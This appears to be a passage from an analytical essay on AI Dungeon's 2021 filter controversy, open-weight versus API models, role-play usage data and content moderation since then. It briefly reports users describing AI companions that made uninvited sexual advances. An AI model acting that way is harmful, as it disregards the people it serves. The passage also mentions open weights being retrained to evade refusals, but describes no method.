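AI Dungeon survived the controversy. AI21 Labs' *How Latitude scaled production of their gaming worlds while reducing costs* (2022) quotes a Latitude executive on serving "thousands of daily players", but dbzer0 wrote that the game had "imploded" and left many people without a home. AI21 Labs was promoting a customer, dbzer0 was promoting an alternative to AI Dungeon, and neither compared player numbers before and after the controversy.

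It is also hard to say how many people left because of the filter itself. The security report came out two days after the filter appeared, so the first rush to NovelAI's Discord server overlapped with the news that outsiders could have read private stories. By the time the beta opened in June, the contractor's leak had given players another reason to leave. Some probably moved because KoboldAI was free, or because NovelAI let them click anywhere in a story to edit it and let them train small add-ons to imitate a particular style. Dragon subscribers who cared mainly about the quality of the writing had good reason to stay.

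### Latitude adopts GPT-J

Latitude eventually adopted GPT-J, the open-weight model its competitors were using. In an undated roadmap, it listed a "New Griffin (a fine-tuned GPT-J model)" among its recent updates. Griffin, AI Dungeon's free version, had previously run on GPT-3. After the change, Griffin and NovelAI's Sigurd were different fine-tuned versions of the same model.

In *What is Griffin?*, Latitude called Griffin one of its "more unexpected" models and warned that players might need to retry or edit its replies more often. For Dragon, the subscribers' version, Latitude went to AI21 Labs, an Israeli company that sold access to its own models. Latitude started with a model of 178 billion parameters and later switched to one with 17 billion, which was cheaper and faster. According to Latitude's *What is Dragon?*, a later 17-billion-parameter model from AI21 Labs recognised references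 that Griffin missed and was better at recalling important parts of the story.

Cost and content rules both played a part in Latitude's move away from OpenAI. A Latitude representative described AI as one of the company's largest ongoing expenses. AI21 Labs wrote that OpenAI's violence policy had restricted swords and fights. AI21 Labs had an interest in making a competitor look restrictive, but Latitude made a similar complaint about OpenAI's filter.

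NovelAI and AI Dungeon also shared a supplier. CoreWeave rented machines to NovelAI, and its *AI Dungeon* presents Latitude's game as a customer too. Latitude still bought access to Dragon's model from another company, but with GPT-J it again had a model that no provider could take away, as it did in 2019.

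## Provider control and open weights: arguments and later evidence

When Latitude adopted GPT-J for the free version of its game, that version was no longer subject to the kind of control OpenAI had used in April 2021. EleutherAI could not have ordered Latitude, NovelAI or a KoboldAI user to install a filter, and would not have known what anyone was writing. OpenAI considers such control a safeguard, but many players who left AI Dungeon had experienced it as an intrusion.

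### The case for API access

OpenAI's main argument when it launched the API in 2020 was that it could not predict what people would do with GPT-3, so it was safer to begin with a small number of approved customers and widen access over time than to publish weights it could not recall. OpenAI's review of each application covered who would use it and how the developer planned to deal with misuse.

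By March 2022, OpenAI had stopped hundreds of actors who were trying to misuse GPT-3. It had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but it also found spam for dubious medical products and people role-playing racist fantasies. OpenAI gave no breakdown of these cases, so it is unclear how often people misused the model to write fiction. OpenAI could also drop restrictions that didn't work. It had limited the length of GPT-3's output to hinder propaganda, but a trial showed that the limits had little effect on violations.

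A later, more serious example comes from OpenAI (2024), which told a US government agency that it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own computers without OpenAI noticing. OpenAI acknowledged the same problem when it released its own open-weight models, gpt-oss, in 2025, warning that attackers could retrain them to get around their refusals and that it would have no way to add safeguards or revoke access.

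This argument is weaker for fiction than for hacking. Hackers benefit from the most capable model available, whereas a player can get an enjoyable story from a much weaker one. GPT-J came out about six weeks after Latitude's filter and was good enough for NovelAI to sell subscriptions. OpenAI could refuse to let its own model write the prohibited content, but a determined player could use another model.

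In 2024, OpenAI listed benefits of publishing model weights, such as letting people run models on their own devices and modify them creatively, as KoboldAI's users were doing. It did not argue that all weights should stay private. It also expected the abilities of the best models to spread eventually, whatever any one company decided, and wanted governments to prepare for that.

### The case against relying on one provider

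A provider has to examine what people write to detect misuse. OpenAI's monitoring uncovered the prohibited stories in 2021, but its efforts to identify such material also exposed private text to the contractor who leaked it. Better security would have reduced this risk but would not have satisfied players who objected to anyone reading their stories.

Providers can also change their rules after a developer has built a product. OpenAI's November 2021 guidelines banned sexual content in general. They also prohibited projects that knowingly generated political or violent content, or knowingly allowed others to, according to IT Pro's *OpenAI tool previously thought 'too dangerous' for the public goes generally available*. Read literally, the rule on violent content would have ruled out most fantasy battles. IT Pro asked OpenAI how it would enforce the rules and whether it would still review each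 developer's project, but had received no answer by the time it published.

OpenAI needs some freedom to change its rules because it cannot foresee every kind of misuse. But it could give customers more notice, at least when the problem is not urgent. A longer deadline would have addressed Latitude's complaint about having to rush its filter, and no one would have had to publish a model's weights. It would also have left the prohibited content in place for longer.

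The threat to Latitude's business came from having only one supplier, and Latitude later used several. In December 2023, Latitude announced in *AI Versions and Updates* that it was adding Mixtral and MythoMax, a storytelling model based on Meta's open-weight Llama 2. Two months later, it recorded an experimental launch of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo alongside another model, Tiefighter, in its *AI Models and Change Log*. Latitude was willing to offer an OpenAI model again once the game no longer depended on one. This suggests that its main problem in 2021 was relying on a single company, more than using an API.

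### AI21's competing API

In August 2021, AI21 Labs opened its largest model, Jurassic-1 Jumbo, to anyone who wanted to build a text application, and named creative writing as one possible use. OpenAI's API was fourteen months old and still had a waitlist. Developers who couldn't get access to GPT-3, or were tired of its restrictions, could now pay to use a model of about the same size. Until then, their main alternative had been a much smaller free model such as GPT-J.

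Latitude became an AI21 customer, which complicates the claim that strict content rules drive people to open weights. AI21 kept Jurassic-1's weights private, as OpenAI did with GPT-3, but Latitude could avoid OpenAI's restrictions on swords and fights by using another provider. Strict rules created demand for alternatives, and open-weight models met only part of it. However, AI21 could also have changed its rules, so its API did not offer the same security as a downloaded model.

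Latitude also wanted to cut its costs, so it is unclear whether it would have switched for looser rules alone.

### Role-play on OpenRouter

The largest public dataset on what people do with open-weight models comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to more than 300 models from different companies. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed over 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic in *State of AI*. Most of the named authors worked for OpenRouter, and the others for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. By late 2025, open-weight models handled about a third of all tokens. About 52% of the tokens they handled were for role-play, a category that includes games and interactive stories, and 15–20% were for programming, the second-largest category.

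Open models also took role-play traffic from closed models, whose weights are private. In May 2025, closed models had about 70% of it, open models from outside China 22%, and Chinese open models 8%. By late 2025, the closed share had fallen to 42% and the share of open models from outside China had risen to 43%, which leaves about 15% for Chinese models. The 43% and 15% figures are less certain because, according to one of the study's captions, Chinese and other open models split the traffic roughly evenly.

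Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that open models appeal to role-players partly because content filters restrict them less. This is plausible, but they did not ask users why they chose a model or measure how often models refused requests. Only 15.4% of role-play tokens across open and closed models were labelled "adult", while nearly 60% were labelled as role-playing games. The low adult share doesn't rule out filters as a motive, since filters can also block violence. The labels were also based on only the first 1,000 characters of each prompt, which in role-play often describe a character or setting, so they could miss a sexual scene later on.

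Price is another possible explanation. Across the service, the average request was about 5,400 tokens long, so an evening of 100 turns might use 540,000. At the average prices in the study, that would cost about 21 cents with DeepSeek V3, an open model, and $1.05 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Someone who played every night would pay about $6 a month instead of $31. Across all models, a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5–0.7% more use, but that figure covers both hobbyists and businesses, and the researchers thought hobbyists cared much more about cost.

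Better open models may also have attracted role-players. Use of open models rose when developers released strong new ones, such as DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, and stayed higher afterwards. Closed models could therefore have lost share in role-play even if no company had tightened its content rules that year. Since 42% of the traffic stayed with closed models, many role-players evidently found their rules acceptable or did not run into them.

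The sample has other weaknesses. OpenRouter categorised about 0.25% of prompts, all from users who had agreed to share data in return for a discount. The sample may therefore include too few people writing the most private stories and too many people on a tight budget. The figures also count tokens rather than people, so a few heavy users could have a large effect.

OpenRouter has no record of models that people run at home, so its data leave out the people who care most about keeping their text on their own computers. Its customers send their text to outside companies even when they choose an open model, so that kind of privacy cannot explain their choice.

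### Complaints about filters

Two smaller studies show how filters affect users. For *Static Vs. Agentic Game Master AI for Facilitating Solo Role-Playing Experiences*, Jørgensen, Tharmabalan and colleagues (2025) built a text game in which OpenAI's models acted as game master. Twelve people tried two versions, and their tasks included defeating an enemy. OpenAI's filters interrupted some players, particularly in combat, where the descriptions could be intense or violent.

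Latitude had feared this problem in 2021, when it decided against OpenAI's filter partly because of fantasy violence. Jørgensen and colleagues designed their test to compare the two versions of their game, so they did not count the interruptions or the players affected. They suggested using a self-hosted model with safeguards suited to the game and its audience. They also expected OpenAI to relax its rules soon, which would make switching less necessary.

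*Technically Love* (Chang, Huh–Yoo and Razi, 2026) examined 3,292 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2025 by people who described romantic or sexual relationships with AI companions. It classed 847 posts (25.7%) as being about platform governance, many of which concerned filters on sexual content and role-play. Some users had paid for a subscription hoping to restore features that a company had restricted, and were disappointed. The odds that a post was about governance rose by about 36% a year.

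Some users gave up on one service but kept using AI companions, and many recommended services with looser moderation. Chang and colleagues did not establish whether those services ran open-weight models. They also could not follow individuals from one service to another, since about 91% of the people posting had done so only once. Five forums about two companion apps, Replika and Character.AI, supplied 93.6% of the posts, and people often go to such forums to complain. The governance category, a quarter of the posts, also included account bans, deleted characters and worries about children seeing explicit material, so complaints about filters alone made up a smaller share.

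Other users wanted firmer limits. In a separate category, about risky or unwanted behaviour, many people described companions that made uninvited sexual advances. AI Dungeon's players had made similar complaints in 2019. A model with no filter would not have helped these users, and the ability to set their own limits would have been more useful.

### Separating the motives

Users may leave a provider over content rules, price, privacy or customisation, and their choice of replacement may depend on the reason. The table compares a competing API such as AI21's, a hosted service built on open weights such as NovelAI, and a model run at home through KoboldAI.

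| Motive | Competing API | Hosted service on open weights | Model on the player's own computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser content rules | If the seller allows it | If the host allows it | The player decides |
| Lower price | Depends on the seller | Depends on the host | No usage fee, but needs suitable hardware |
| Privacy | The seller receives the text | The host receives the text | The text can stay at home |
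| Customisation | Only what the seller offers | The host can retrain the model; players get what it offers | The player can change or replace the model |
| Protection from withdrawal | None | The host keeps its copy, but players depend on the host | The player keeps a copy |

A player who wants looser rules or a lower price doesn't necessarily need open weights, because a company with a private model could offer both. Someone who wants complete privacy or a model that nobody can withdraw has a stronger reason to want them. AI Dungeon's players had reason to want all four by June 2021, so it is impossible to tell from their departure which mattered most. A better test would be to follow the same people before and after a provider changed its content rules but kept its prices and models the same.

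### When self-run systems leak

Running a model independently protects privacy only if the operator sets it up properly. *Security Flaw in AI Chatbots Exposes Explicit User Fantasies* (Kost, 2025) reports that the security company UpGuard found about 400 exposed systems running llama.cpp, a free program for operating AI models, and that 117 of them were leaking users' prompts onto the open web. The prompts, collected over 24 hours, included explicit sexual role-play, and several scenarios depicted child sexual abuse.

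The leaks contained no usernames or similar personal details, but the text itself could have identified someone, as with the Taskup excerpts. The users may not have known that their chatbot ran on a badly configured server. Some could have been customers of a small service rather than people running their own model, in which case they had to trust its operator as AI Dungeon's players had trusted Latitude.

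AetherDevSecOps could report the 2021 flaw to Latitude, which repaired it for every player at once. With 117 separate systems, someone had to find and contact each operator. No provider was in OpenAI's position to notice the abuse scenarios and require the operators to act. The models' developers could not withdraw copies already in use.

UpGuard's figures do not show how common either problem is. Kost does not estimate how many llama.cpp systems were secure or say what share of the prompts depicted abuse, and the search would not have found people who run a model offline on their own computers. UpGuard sells security services, so it has an interest in publicising such failures, but its finding shows that private role-play can leak without a large company being involved.

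### Latitude's and OpenAI's rules since 2021

Latitude now tries to block the prohibited content without monitoring the player. According to Latitude's *How does content moderation work?*, an undated page with a 2024 copyright notice, an automatic limit stops the AI from generating content that promotes or glorifies the sexual exploitation of children. The game prepares several possible replies to each action, so if the filter rejects one, the player can receive another. If none passes, the player sees a message explaining what happened and how to continue.

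Players face no penalty for reaching this limit in private, single-player stories, and no person reviews what they wrote. The filter may still produce false positives, but the player now loses one reply instead of an account. It also no longer matters whether the player or the model introduced a theme, an issue over which Latitude unfairly banned people in 2021.

The drawback is that Latitude takes no action against someone who repeatedly tries to produce the prohibited content, and it cannot learn from those attempts by reading them. It has given up some of the oversight that OpenAI considers a main advantage of API access. Latitude is stricter about published work. An AI gives each scenario an age rating before publication, and the scenario's creator can ask a person to check it.

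Latitude now encrypts saved stories but, like NovelAI, has to send the model readable text. If another company runs the model, the player's privacy also depends on that company's practices, and the company's content rules could apply too. Latitude therefore has the most control over content limits when it runs an open-weight model itself.

OpenAI has moved away from the broad language of its 2021 guidelines. By March 2025, it endorsed "intellectual freedom" in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, and explained this as letting people explore, debate and create without arbitrary restrictions. Under the Spec, models would still refuse some requests from users and developers, for reasons OpenAI set out, so a game studio could not switch off every restriction.

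OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for model behaviour. In the 2025 version, OpenAI tried to balance users' autonomy with precautions against facilitating harm or abuse. These principles allow more fiction than a general ban on violent or sexual themes would, but they do not guarantee that any particular adult story is allowed. OpenAI still sets the limits and can change them, as it did while Latitude depended on GPT-3.
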